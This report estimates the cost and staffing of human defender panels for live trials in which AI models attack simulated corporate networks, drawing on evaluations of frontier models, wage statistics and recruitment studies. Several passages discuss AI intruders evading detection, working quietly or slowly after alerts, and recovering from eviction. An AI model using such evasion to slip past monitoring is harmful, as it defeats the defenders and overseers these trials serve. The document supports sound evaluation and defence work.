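# Cost and staffing of human defender panels for AI intrusion assessments

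## What is a human defender panel, and why do tests of AI intruders mostly lack one?

A human defender panel is a group of people who monitor a computer network during a security test and respond when an AI system breaks into it. Security practitioners also call this group a blue team and the attackers, whether human, AI or both, the red team. Human red and blue teams have practised against each other for decades, but most tests of AI attackers have had no defenders. Governments and AI developers use intrusion tests to judge how dangerous a new model could be if misused, so it matters whether anyone in the test was trying to stop the model.

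The test takes place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. The evaluator gives the model a machine with hacking tools and a goal, such as copying a protected database or taking over an administrator's account. Software called a scaffold sends the model's commands to the network and returns the output. The model reads the output, chooses its next command, and continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of time or tokens (the fragments of text that developers count to measure and price a model's use). A run is undefended if no person or AI responds to the intrusion, even if automatic protection such as antivirus software is on.

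### Who takes part in a live trial

A live trial is one complete run of an AI attack against one defender panel. The attacker is the model with its scaffold. The defenders do the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and handles incidents. A white cell runs the exercise, enforces its rules and decides disputed outcomes. For example, it might rule on whether a defender may disconnect the whole company, which would stop the intruder but also halt the business. Range engineers build the network, keep it working and reset it after each trial.

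Suppose the model has stolen a clerk's password and uses it at three in the morning to log in to a file server, and monitoring software raises an alert. A defender has to pick that alert out from many harmless ones and decide that it deserves attention. The defender then investigates by reading the logs of the server, the clerk's computer and the network to find out where the login came from and what else the account has touched. To contain the intrusion, the defender disconnects the machine and disables the account. Evicting the model is harder, because it may by now have a second password or have left a hidden remote-access program on another machine, and it can use any access the defender misses to get back in.

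In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber defence agency, listed work that AI could help defenders do, including most of these tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* summarises the list as sorting alerts, finding patterns across logs, blocking traffic, quarantining suspicious processes and revoking users' access. In most organisations, people still have to make the judgements that connect one task to the next. They have to decide when to act, for instance, because acting too early shows the intruder which foothold the panel knows about, while waiting for certainty gives it more time.

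People have taken the defenders' place against an automated attacker at least once, on a very small scale. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) is mainly a study of defence software, but it includes a comparison in which five people with experience in log analysis did the same job on the same range. Three faced one strategy of the automated attacker, Lore, and two faced another, while simulated users generated ordinary background traffic. Five people split across two attack strategies cannot establish much about human defenders in general. The setup is suitable for a human defender panel, though, because a machine attacks and people see the traces and respond while the attack is still going on.

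### What AISI has tested so far

AISI's ranges for AI attackers are the best documented, and they show how far testing has gone without a panel. The older of the two most relevant ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, with the steps grouped into nine milestones so that a model that stalls halfway earns a partial score.

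In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. AISI had introduced both ranges in an earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven earlier models on them.

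AISI's April evaluation noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. The institute therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for malicious behaviour) and real-time incident response. In May AISI again promised active defences, but in July *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed the same gaps.

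AISI delivered part of the plan on 1 December 2026 with *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route left by the builders for the model to find. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate domains (corporate, management and research), encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, and endpoint protection. The model started without login credentials for those domains and had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account.

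OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed; an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours at $429. The times were measured, while the costs are estimates that cover model usage but not wages.

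By the definition above, all of these runs were undefended. Zorz reports that the range had automated endpoint protection but no SOC, and that neither a human nor an AI responded to incidents. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking, so the results show what the models can do without those safeguards rather than what a member of the public could get from them. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines.

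A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that AISI considers the models to have in effect started with a foothold. In the next version of the range, AISI will test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately. The error matters more for questions about defenders than about attack skill, because a break-in through the outward-facing machines is often a defender's first chance to notice an intruder, and the models could skip that step.

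### What an undefended run leaves unknown

The Zero Energy results don't establish whether anyone would have noticed GPT-6.2 Astra at work. The model received only its objective, with no instruction to stay quiet, and no analyst was reading alerts. It might have been loud throughout and still have scored 12 out of 12. It might also be able to work much more quietly when it has a reason to.

Other tests offer a little evidence on stealth. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on short evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. AISI found that one of these models solved Zero Energy in every completed run and the other in none. Models seem to have improved much faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection. Short tasks are a weak guide to a two-day intrusion, and the two evaluators used different environments.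 Still, the near-tie is a reason to doubt that a model's rank on an undefended range carries over to a defended one.

How well a model would recover from eviction is also unknown. A model that loses its stolen account after ten hours has to work out what happened and find another way in while people are looking for it. Both Astra models built their own tools and ran experiments when standard techniques failed, which suggests that they might recover well. This is a guess, though, because nobody on Zero Energy ever took away anything they had gained.

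Even an unsuccessful defence can slow an intruder down. On a range with no defenders, a slow run just uses extra tokens, but when a panel is on duty, each additional hour gives someone another chance to look at the right log. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 27 hours longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Both models have perfect scores without defenders, but a test with a competent panel might well have shown a difference between them.

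### The case for live opposition, and the reply

AISI argues for adding defenders because, as it warned in April, ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Zero Energy, a much harder range, was meant to delay this, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. An even harder range might delay it by a few months. Live defenders add a different kind of difficulty because they react to what the attacker does.

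Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND. In earlier work, they gave people an AI chatbot and up to eight hours to solve a set of hacking puzzles, and the participants almost never solved the harder ones. When the researchers gave the same puzzles to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They infer that tests against passive targets are close to exhausted. They add that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which a test with only an attacker leaves out. If so, an evaluator who measures only the offensive gain will overstate the net danger.

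How much that omission matters now is debatable. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, the missing defensive gain is small for now. That would weaken one part of RAND's argument but not the rest, since even a panel with no AI help can notice an intruder and remove it.

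A test without defenders is still informative. A company with no SOC is in much the same position as the undefended range, so the test leaves out nothing important for that company. The NCSC responded to the current models without waiting for defended trials. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it tells all organisations that AI progress has changed the risks they face, and Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants them to reassess their resilience now.

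Undefended runs are also a sensible filter. Unless they blunder, defenders only make an attack harder, so a model that fails on an undefended range is a poor candidate for an expensive live trial. The filter is imperfect, because AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The case for a panel is strongest when a model wins every undefended run, since more of those runs would add little information about success or failure.

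### Why the defenders are missing, and who they could be

Sperisen and colleagues say that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to construct, and that their outcome depends on how skilled the defenders are. AISI's schedule suggests another reason for leaving out human defenders. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The published median of 15.4 hours and fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes imply that the twelve runs took at least 124 hours in total. Four days contain only 96 hours, so some of the runs must have overlapped. Software can attack several copies of a network at once, through the night, but one panel of people cannot defend them all, which directly affects the price of a live trial. Some researchers have used AI defenders instead. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares attacks on the same ranges with and without them.

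The result of a live trial depends on the defenders' skill, since a model that slips past beginners may fail against experts. Professional security analysts are the most obvious choice for a panel because they do this work every day, either in a company's own SOC or at a firm that monitors other companies' networks. Military cyber exercises are another source, as their service members and civilian specialists already defend simulated networks against human red teams. University teams train for defence competitions, but few of their members have handled a real incident. Volunteers range from hobbyists to working professionals, and an organiser usually has to turn them into a team first.

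## What does one live trial cost?

One live trial with three professional defenders probably costs between $5,000 and $13,000 if the attack lasts as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The model accounts for $168 of that. These estimates combine official wage statistics and measured run times with assumptions about support staff, and they exclude the cost of building the network.

### The parts of the bill

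An evaluator can add up the cost of one trial as follows:

cost per trial = F/n + (s × h × r) + (s × b × r) + W + R + T

F is the fixed cost, which does not depend on the number of trials, and n is the number of trials that share it. Building the range is usually the largest item in F. The remaining terms make up the marginal cost, which is the extra spending on each additional trial.

The panel has s seats and the run lasts h hours, so staffing it takes s × h seat-hours, where one seat-hour is one defender on duty for one hour. Each defender costs r per hour. Before the attack starts, each defender also spends b hours in briefing, learning the rules, the monitoring tools and what ordinary traffic looks like on this network. W is the cost of the white cell and the range engineers during the trial, R is the cost of resetting the range afterwards, and T is the cost of the model's tokens.

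Evaluators' published prices for AI intrusion tests usually include only T. Salary surveys also leave out what the employer spends on leave, insurance and pensions, and advertised contractor rates normally leave out the recruitment agency's fee. Briefing, refereeing and resets are easy to overlook because people already on the payroll often do them.

### What an hour of a defender's time costs

In the United States, the median information security analyst earned $62.11 an hour, or $129,180 a year, in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $75,090 and the highest-paid tenth more than $199,850, or about $36 and $96 an hour over a standard working year. Besides SOC staff, the occupation includes people who mostly write security policies and recovery plans.

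A full-time private-sector worker costs an employer, on average, about 1.46 times the worker's wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average cost at $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026, of which wages were $36.97. Applying that ratio to security analysts' wages gives a low rate of $53 an hour, a middle rate of $91 and a high rate of $140. The ratio is an average across all occupations and may be too high for well-paid analysts, because some benefits, such as health insurance, do not rise in proportion to salary.

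British pay is lower. The Fraser of Allander Institute's *The Cyber Security Industry in the UK and Scotland* (2026) gives a median of £54,186 a year for cyber security professionals. WageArea's *cyber security professional salary guide*, which draws on the official 2025 earnings survey, gives £54,816 a year and £27.73 an hour. The two annual figures differ only by two swapped digits, so one may be a typo, but the gap is too small to matter here. Across all occupations, the median full-time employee earned £19.67 an hour in April 2025, according to ONS, the UK's statistics office. Assuming British overheads are proportionally the same as American ones, a security professional would cost an employer about £40 an hour.

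An evaluator that needs people for a short time is more likely to hire contractors, who charge more partly because they have to cover their own time off. IT Jobs Watch's *Cybersecurity Analyst Contract Job Trends* (2026) collects day rates from British job adverts. In the six months to mid-March 2026, the median was £585, with a tenth of rates below £321 and a tenth above £761. Assuming an eight-hour day, these are equivalent to £73, £40 and £95 an hour.

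These figures are rough because only 38 adverts quoted a day rate and the median had jumped from £475 a year earlier. Evidence on SOC analysts is similar. IT Jobs Watch's *SOC Analyst Contracts* (2025) reports a median of £500 a day in the six months to May 2025. Sanderson's *SOC Analyst* (2026) lists a recruitment firm's August 2026 offer of £545 to £590 a day for two analysts with security clearance. Those contracts were for 6 to 18 months. Someone hired for two shifts, one of them at night, would probably want more.

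### Panel wages and token prices

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a three-seat panel covering it would work 46.2 seat-hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would require 127.8 seat-hours. At an illustrative $100 per seat-hour, the defenders would cost $4,620 for the first run and $12,780 for the second. The table repeats the calculation with the rates above. The run times were measured, but the panel costs are estimates because nobody defended these runs.

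| Rate per seat-hour | Where the rate comes from | 15.4-hour run | 42.6-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $53 | US employee, lowest-paid tenth, with overheads | $2,449 | $6,773 |
| $91 | US employee, median, with overheads | $4,204 | $11,630 |
| $140 | US employee, highest-paid tenth, with overheads | $6,468 | $17,892 |
| £40 | UK contractor, low rate | £1,848 | £5,112 |
| £73 | UK contractor, median | £3,373 | £9,329 |
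| £95 | UK contractor, high rate | £4,389 | £12,141 |

The model usage for these two runs cost $168 and $429, or about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra. Three defenders at the median American rate of $91 an hour cost $273 an hour, about 25 times as much as the model in the shorter run and 27 times as much in the longer one. The ratio barely changes because both costs grow with time. The fastest run, which Constantin prices at $50 for 5 hours 18 minutes, comes to a little over $9 an hour.

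Other models are cheaper still. In July, AISI priced a run of up to 100 million tokens on its ranges at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so its actual bill may have differed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used fewer tokens, 73.1 million according to Zorz, but each token cost more.

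Using a cheap model as the attacker barely reduces the cost of a live trial. If DeepSeek V4-Pro kept a panel busy for 15.4 hours, the defenders would still cost $4,204 at the median American rate, and its cheaper tokens would save less than $170. The choice of attacker affects the total cost mainly through how long the attack lasts.

That creates a problem for evaluators who want to give a model plenty of time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so it made sense to let them continue.

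Extending a trial is expensive when a panel is on duty. GPT-6.2 Astra used about 4.7 million tokens an hour in its median run. At that rate, another 10 million tokens would take a little over two hours and cost $23, while three defenders would cost about $575 for the same time. An evaluator on a tight budget would be tempted to stop early and might miss successes that come only late in a run.

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its undefended runs, so its cost per success was its average cost per run. If a panel held it to three successes in 12 runs of the same length, the attacker would need about $670 in tokens for each success, four times as much as before. That result would help show the value of the defence, but getting it would take about $50,000 of defenders'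 time.

### Briefing, referees, engineers and the range itself

The defender seats may be only about half of the marginal cost. The next table shows the costs of a hypothetical trial. It assumes four hours of briefing per defender, one white-cell referee and one engineer on duty throughout, and four hours of engineering work to reset the range. Everyone costs $91 an hour.

| Part of the bill | 15.4-hour run | 42.6-hour run |
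|---|---|---|
| Defenders on duty | $4,204 | $11,630 |
| Briefing and familiarisation | $1,092 | $1,092 |
| White cell | $1,401 | $3,877 |
| Range engineer | $1,401 | $3,877 |
| Reset | $364 | $364 |
| Model tokens | $168 | $429 |
| Marginal cost of the trial | about $8,630 | about $21,270 |

If everyone is paid the low American rate, the shorter trial costs about $5,100 and the longer one $12,600. At the high rate, they cost $13,200 and $32,500. These totals exclude agency fees, extra pay for night work and the computers that run the simulated network.

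Four hours of briefing may well be too little. Analysts in a company's own SOC have had months to learn which servers are busy at night and which administrator often mistypes a password. A panel that has just arrived on a range knows none of this, so a model could beat it for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill. Doubling the briefing to eight hours adds $1,092, far less than the cost of a wasted trial. It would raise the cost of the longer run by about 5%.

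The fixed cost is harder to estimate. Zero Energy took five months to build. If four engineers had each worked 150 hours a month at $91 an hour, the labour would have cost $273,000. That is $22,750 per trial if 12 trials shared the range, or $2,730 if 100 did. The team size is a guess, so these figures only show how strongly the fixed cost per trial depends on the number of trials.

Undefended runs can share that cost, so the panel shouldn't be charged for the whole range. An evaluator that already has a range and is deciding whether to add defenders should look mainly at the marginal cost, plus the cost of anything it has to build for them. That includes a system to collect logs, a console for reading them, and probably simulated employees. Zorz notes that Zero Energy had no real users and none of the clutter that builds up on an old network. On a network that quiet, almost any unusual login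 would be the attacker's, so the panel would have a much easier job than a real SOC does.

### Shifts, nights and handovers

Multiplying seats by hours gives the amount of work but not the number of people needed. Suppose a 15.4-hour attack starts at nine on Monday morning. It ends at 12:24 on Tuesday morning, so it spans two eight-hour shifts, and filling three seats takes six people. A 42.6-hour attack that starts at the same time ends at 3:36 on Wednesday morning, so it spans six shifts. Nine people can cover it if each works two shifts with 16 hours off in between.

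People expect to be paid for the whole shift even if the attack ends partway through. The shorter run therefore uses 48 paid seat-hours instead of 46.2, and the longer one uses 144 instead of 127.8. At $91 an hour, paying for full shifts adds $164 to the shorter run and $1,474 to the longer one.

Handovers add to the cost because the outgoing defenders need time to explain which accounts they distrust and which machines they have already cleaned. A rushed explanation gives the intruder an opening. Half an hour of overlap takes 1.5 seat-hours for a three-seat panel, so the five handovers in a 42.6-hour run cost about $680.

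Nobody knows beforehand how long a run will last. Planning around the median is risky because about half of the runs last at least that long. An evaluator that booked two shifts for GPT-6.2 Astra would have to be ready to extend them or cut off many of its runs. But a run as short as the fastest one would leave about 32 of the 48 paid seat-hours unused.

Pausing the trial overnight might avoid night work. The evaluator would freeze the model and the simulated network at 5 p.m. and restart both the next morning. A 15.4-hour run would then take two working days, and a 42.6-hour run would take five full days and part of a sixth. Some defence competitions for people already divide their time similarly. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude in a regional student competition in 2025, describes teams defending their networks for 16 hours over two days.

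However, pausing can cause temporary logins to expire when the network's clock jumps forward. It can also let defenders spend the evening thinking about the attack while the model is stopped. A paused trial also doesn't test how well a tired or thinly staffed night shift would cope, even though real intruders can choose when to attack.

Some evaluators may instead want a panel that is always ready, for example because they do not know when a model will arrive. Staffing one seat around the clock for a week takes 168 hours, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave. In the American figures, employers pay about 12 cents in leave for every dollar of wages for time worked, which implies roughly one hour off for every eight or nine on duty. Leave therefore raises the requirement to about 4.7 people per seat. A three-seat panel would need about 14 people on the payroll, and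 the seats alone would cost nearly $46,000 a week at the median rate, whether or not anyone attacked.

### Twelve trials at once, or one after another

Twelve undefended runs can go in parallel and take only as long as the slowest one, but a single panel has to face the attacks one at a time. Twelve trials of 15.4 hours take 185 hours of panel time, which is nearly eight days without a break or 23 eight-hour working days. For a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, the total is 511 hours, or about 64 working days.

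Hiring more panels finishes the trials sooner but doesn't change the number of seat-hours. Twelve trials need about 554 seat-hours with either one panel or twelve, which costs roughly $50,000 at $91 per seat-hour. Running all twelve at once means filling 36 seats, which takes 72 people if there are two shifts. An evaluator could compromise with three panels, each facing four attacks. That would take about 62 hours of round-the-clock work and 18 people in the first 16 hours alone.

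Using one panel for all twelve trials saves about $12,000 under the assumptions above, because the evaluator briefs the defenders once instead of twelve times. But by the fourth trial the defenders know the network well and have seen how this model tends to move around it, so if they win a later trial, that may be because they have improved rather than because the model is weak. The evaluator could limit this by changing the network between trials, but each reset would then take more engineering work.

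Having one panel watch several attacked networks at the same time would also save money, and firms that monitor other companies' systems do work across many clients. But each defender would have less attention for each intrusion, and the model might win because the panel was busy elsewhere. That could be a realistic test of an overstretched SOC, but it would be a poor substitute for twelve trials against a full panel.

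### How defenders could change the length of a run

All of these estimates rely on undefended run times, which are only a guide to how long a contested attack would last. Defenders could make it much shorter. If they remove the model in the third hour and the rules end the trial there, the panel has used 9 seat-hours, which cost $819 at the median American rate. Defenders could also prolong the attack by removing accounts that the model then has to replace. A 24-hour run would use 72 seat-hours and cost $6,552. A model told to stay hidden might also deliberately work slowly or wait for hours after an alert.

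A time limit would make the cost predictable. With a 16-hour limit, the evaluator would pay for at most 48 seat-hours, or $4,368, not counting handovers. But the limit would also let the panel win by delaying the attacker. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours without defenders, so it would probably lose most of its trials under a 16-hour limit even if the panel did nothing. For slow models, the evaluator would have to pay for a longer limit or accept that the result partly measures speed.

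## What does it take to hire professional security analysts?

Researchers have more than once recruited over a hundred security professionals for a study, but most participants worked alone on short tasks. A defender panel has to work as a team at fixed hours, possibly overnight, so an evaluator often needs agreement from the analysts' employers as well as the analysts themselves.

An evaluator can get a panel in four main ways. It can hire contractors one by one, borrow an intact team from an employer, buy a managed monitoring service (in which an outside firm watches a customer's network from its own SOC), or test an organisation's SOC in place. The lead times below are rough guesses, except the last, which comes from a published estimate for tests on banks.

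| Route | Price basis | Lead time | What the employer loses | What the team knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contractors | Hourly, daily or flat fee | Several weeks | Nothing, unless they also have a regular job | Often neither the tools nor each other |
| Borrowed team | Fee to the employer, or free training | One to three months | Cover on its own network | Each other, and perhaps the tools |
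| Managed monitoring service | Subscription | Several weeks | Some attention to other customers | Its tools and each other, but not the network |
| An organisation's own SOC | Price of a full attack test | 9 to 12 months | Staff time, and some risk to live systems | Tools, colleagues and network |

### What professionals charge for a short job

The clearest pay figure comes from a study of attackers, so it is useful for estimating pay and planning recruitment but not for judging how well people defend. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) compared how well ten professionals and several AI agents found weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers recruited the professionals through word of mouth, security communities and professional bodies, and selected them using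 a questionnaire about education, certificates and published discoveries. They paid each person a flat $2,000, gave them four days of access and asked for at least ten hours of work.

That is $200 an hour for someone who worked exactly ten hours, less for anyone who worked longer and more for anyone who stopped early. The paper's figure for a professional tester is $60 an hour, which matches the average American salary it quotes ($125,034) spread over a full working year. The difference suggests that salary figures badly understate what a stranger charges for a few days' work.

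If defenders were paid $200 an hour, including for their briefing, the hypothetical 15.4-hour trial priced earlier would cost about $15,000 instead of $8,630. The 42.6-hour trial would cost about $36,500. Defenders might want more than $200 because they would have to be on duty whenever the model is running, while the attackers in this study could choose their hours within the four days.

The ten participants cost $20,000 in fees. The two runs of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own AI agent, cost $1,236 in model usage, and the better run beat nine of the ten people. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that logistics kept the sample too small for proper statistical tests. They only had to recruit individuals, whereas an evaluator that wanted ten panels of three would need 30 people, even if every attack fit into one shift.

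Participants' results also varied widely, despite careful selection. On a scale that combined the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses each person found, the best participant scored 111.4 and the worst 25.4. Luck probably explains some of the gap, since most weaknesses turned up in only one or two people's reports. But two panels hired in the same way could differ a lot in skill, and the evaluator might mistake that difference for a difference between models. Giving each candidate a short investigation exercise would help. A practice day for the panel would also help, because contractors who have never met have to work out who decides what.

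### How larger studies found their participants

Contracts with employers can deliver far more people. In *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether decoy machines slow attackers down, 132 professional red teamers each spent two days attacking a simulated network. The researchers subcontracted them through companies in several American states and ran sessions of up to ten people, so they needed at least 14 sessions. Sandia National Laboratories, which helped run the study, says a research organisation within the US National Security Agency sponsored it.

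The total price isn't public, but the staff time alone would cost about $192,000 at the $91 hourly rate used earlier, assuming 132 people worked two eight-hour days, or 2,112 hours in total. Those hours would staff 44 trials with a three-seat panel paid for two full shifts per trial. Participants got only one day on each version of the network, although most of them normally spent one to two weeks on a job. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call this limit "a monetary necessity".

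Most participants were used to working in groups of two or three, but the researchers had them work alone to get a larger sample. An evaluator of AI attackers can't do this as easily, because analysts in a security operations center (SOC) hand investigations to one another. In panels of three, 132 people would produce 44 results instead of 132.

The contracts also solved the problem of getting people to take part in the psychological side of the study. That part was voluntary and earned a $25 gift card, yet 126 of the 132 agreed to it. They had already travelled to the site for work. Those who declined wrote a longer report instead, so nobody could go home early by refusing.

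The largest recent study of people doing SOC work used much shorter tasks. In July and August 2025, the industry association Cloud Security Alliance (2025) randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to investigate alerts with or without an AI tool from Dropzone AI. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), each participant handled two simulated cases, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about a series of failed logins.

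This is good evidence that an organiser with the right contacts can reach SOC staff in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about panels, because the analysts could review past alerts whenever they had a free hour and didn't have to evict an active intruder. Dropzone supported the project, though the alliance says the company had no influence over its content.

The results suggest that analysts may become less thorough over long shifts. Virtualization Review reports that the completeness of investigations fell from the first case to the second, by 29% among people working manually and by 16% among those with the AI tool. The two cases differed, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline, but two investigations are a light workload compared with a night shift.

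The evaluator would also have to decide whether a panel may use AI tools. Participants with an AI tool finished the two cases 45% and 61% faster. The gain in accuracy is less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance puts it at 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review's scores (97% with the tool against 86% without, then 85% against 81%) imply gains of about 13% and 5%.

AISI has already commissioned one human study on this scale, with attackers rather than defenders. That study, the RAND experiment with chatbots and hacking puzzles mentioned earlier, had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). It deliberately tested people below expert level, who are easier to find than experienced analysts, and still took about five months.

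### Shortages, on-call duty and confidentiality

Experienced analysts are hard to recruit, even for research that suits them. *How It's Made*, a 2026 study of how people write intrusion detection rules, worked with a commercial SOC and used its training material, but notes that senior analysts had little time. It relied mainly on students and kept the few experts as a separate benchmark.

CleverX's *How to recruit IT security professionals for research* attributes the difficulty of recruiting them to understaffing, constant on-call duty and a trained suspicion of unexpected messages, which leads many to delete an invitation as if it were a phishing email. CleverX sells recruitment services, so it has a reason to make recruitment sound difficult, but academic experience also suggests that it is.

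For *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (2024), researchers approached US government threat hunters, who search networks for intruders that automated tools have missed. One of the researchers had security clearance and had done the same job. Of the 17 people they contacted directly, 10 agreed to take part. When the researchers tried analysts at the Departments of Energy and Defense, where they had no such connection, they got one reply.

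Other studies have also depended on personal contacts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which interviewed SOC staff about AI, recruited ten participants through the researchers' industry network and nine through LinkedIn, and paid none of them. People who agree to an unpaid interview about their job may not be willing to work an unpaid night shift.

Small rewards attract people but don't necessarily keep them. *Honeyquest* (2024), an online study of which decoys tempt attackers, began advertising a €50 gift card draw a few days into its second phase. It reports that 18 of the 22 security professionals in that phase joined afterwards, but only eight of them answered enough questions to qualify for the draw. Dropouts are a bigger problem for a defender trial than for a survey, because losing one of three defenders in the tenth hour would probably ruin the trial.

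On-call duty creates the same risk, because an analyst may have to leave the trial when their employer has a real incident. One spare defender per shift would cover the absence. For a 15.4-hour attack that spans two eight-hour shifts, the spares would add 16 paid hours, or $1,456 at the $91 hourly rate.

Confidentiality requirements can also discourage people from taking part. In *The Tularosa Study*, participants had to sign an agreement not to reveal the task, the network's weaknesses or its defences, even to other participants. An evaluator testing an unreleased model would need at least as much secrecy, and the developer might insist on its own terms. Borrowed staff would know how their employer detects attacks, which the employer will want to keep private.

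Analysts may not want their employer to learn that they overlooked an AI intruder for six hours. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues addressed this worry by promising not to give any employer its staff's results. A similar promise would be sensible for a defender panel, but it would remove one benefit an employer might hope to get from lending its staff.

### Borrowing a team

A team that already works together has habits that contractors would have to develop during the trial. Its members know who is good at reading Windows logs and who has authority to shut down a server. Analysts can also reach agreement faster with colleagues they trust.

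A SOC that lends out analysts still has to watch its own network. Under the earlier assumptions, staffing three seats around the clock requires about 14 people, and a 15.4-hour trial with three seats uses six. A SOC of 14 that lent six people would have to run its normal rota with the other eight. Only a much larger SOC could do this comfortably. A smaller one could lend a single shift, which might be enough for a fast model or a trial with an eight-hour limit.

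The headcount of a security operations center (SOC) can overstate how many experienced analysts it has. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a university SOC with 10 to 20 student analysts at a time but only two full-time analysts and two managers. An evaluator that wanted three experienced defenders from it would need at least one of the managers. The evaluator may also need to check the managers' description of the team, since *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts about how well things worked.

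Approaching whole teams seems to work for less demanding requests. Cyentia's *Voice of the Analyst Study*, an older survey of 160 SOC analysts and managers, reached 87 of them through whole SOC teams and the other 73 individually, many through LinkedIn. One manager's consent can bring in a whole group, so the evaluator can send far fewer messages.

The nearest thing to a public trial with borrowed teams was a Standoff exercise that Positive Technologies, a security software company, ran at an IT forum in Russia in October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports that the defenders spent eight hours investigating attacks by both people and AI agents. They came from government, finance, banking, retail, property, telecoms and IT, and CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите* (2026) describes them as security teams from leading Russian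 companies.

Each team had to reconstruct attacks from the point of entry to the final goal and work out whether a person or an autonomous agent was responsible. The judges considered possible harm to the business as well as technical accuracy. They gave more weight to thorough evidence after a leak of personal data, and to speed after damage to equipment. The team NullSec won by preserving the most profit for the simulated business, and the team beCloud won a prize for identifying the source of attacks most accurately.

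Antipov gives no budget and doesn't say who paid the defenders. Their employers probably paid their normal salaries for the day and received training and some publicity in return. At the $91 hourly rate, three analysts would cost an employer $2,184 for eight hours, a modest price for practice against a new kind of attacker. An evaluator could offer employers the same arrangement, although a confidential test of an unreleased model would provide no publicity.

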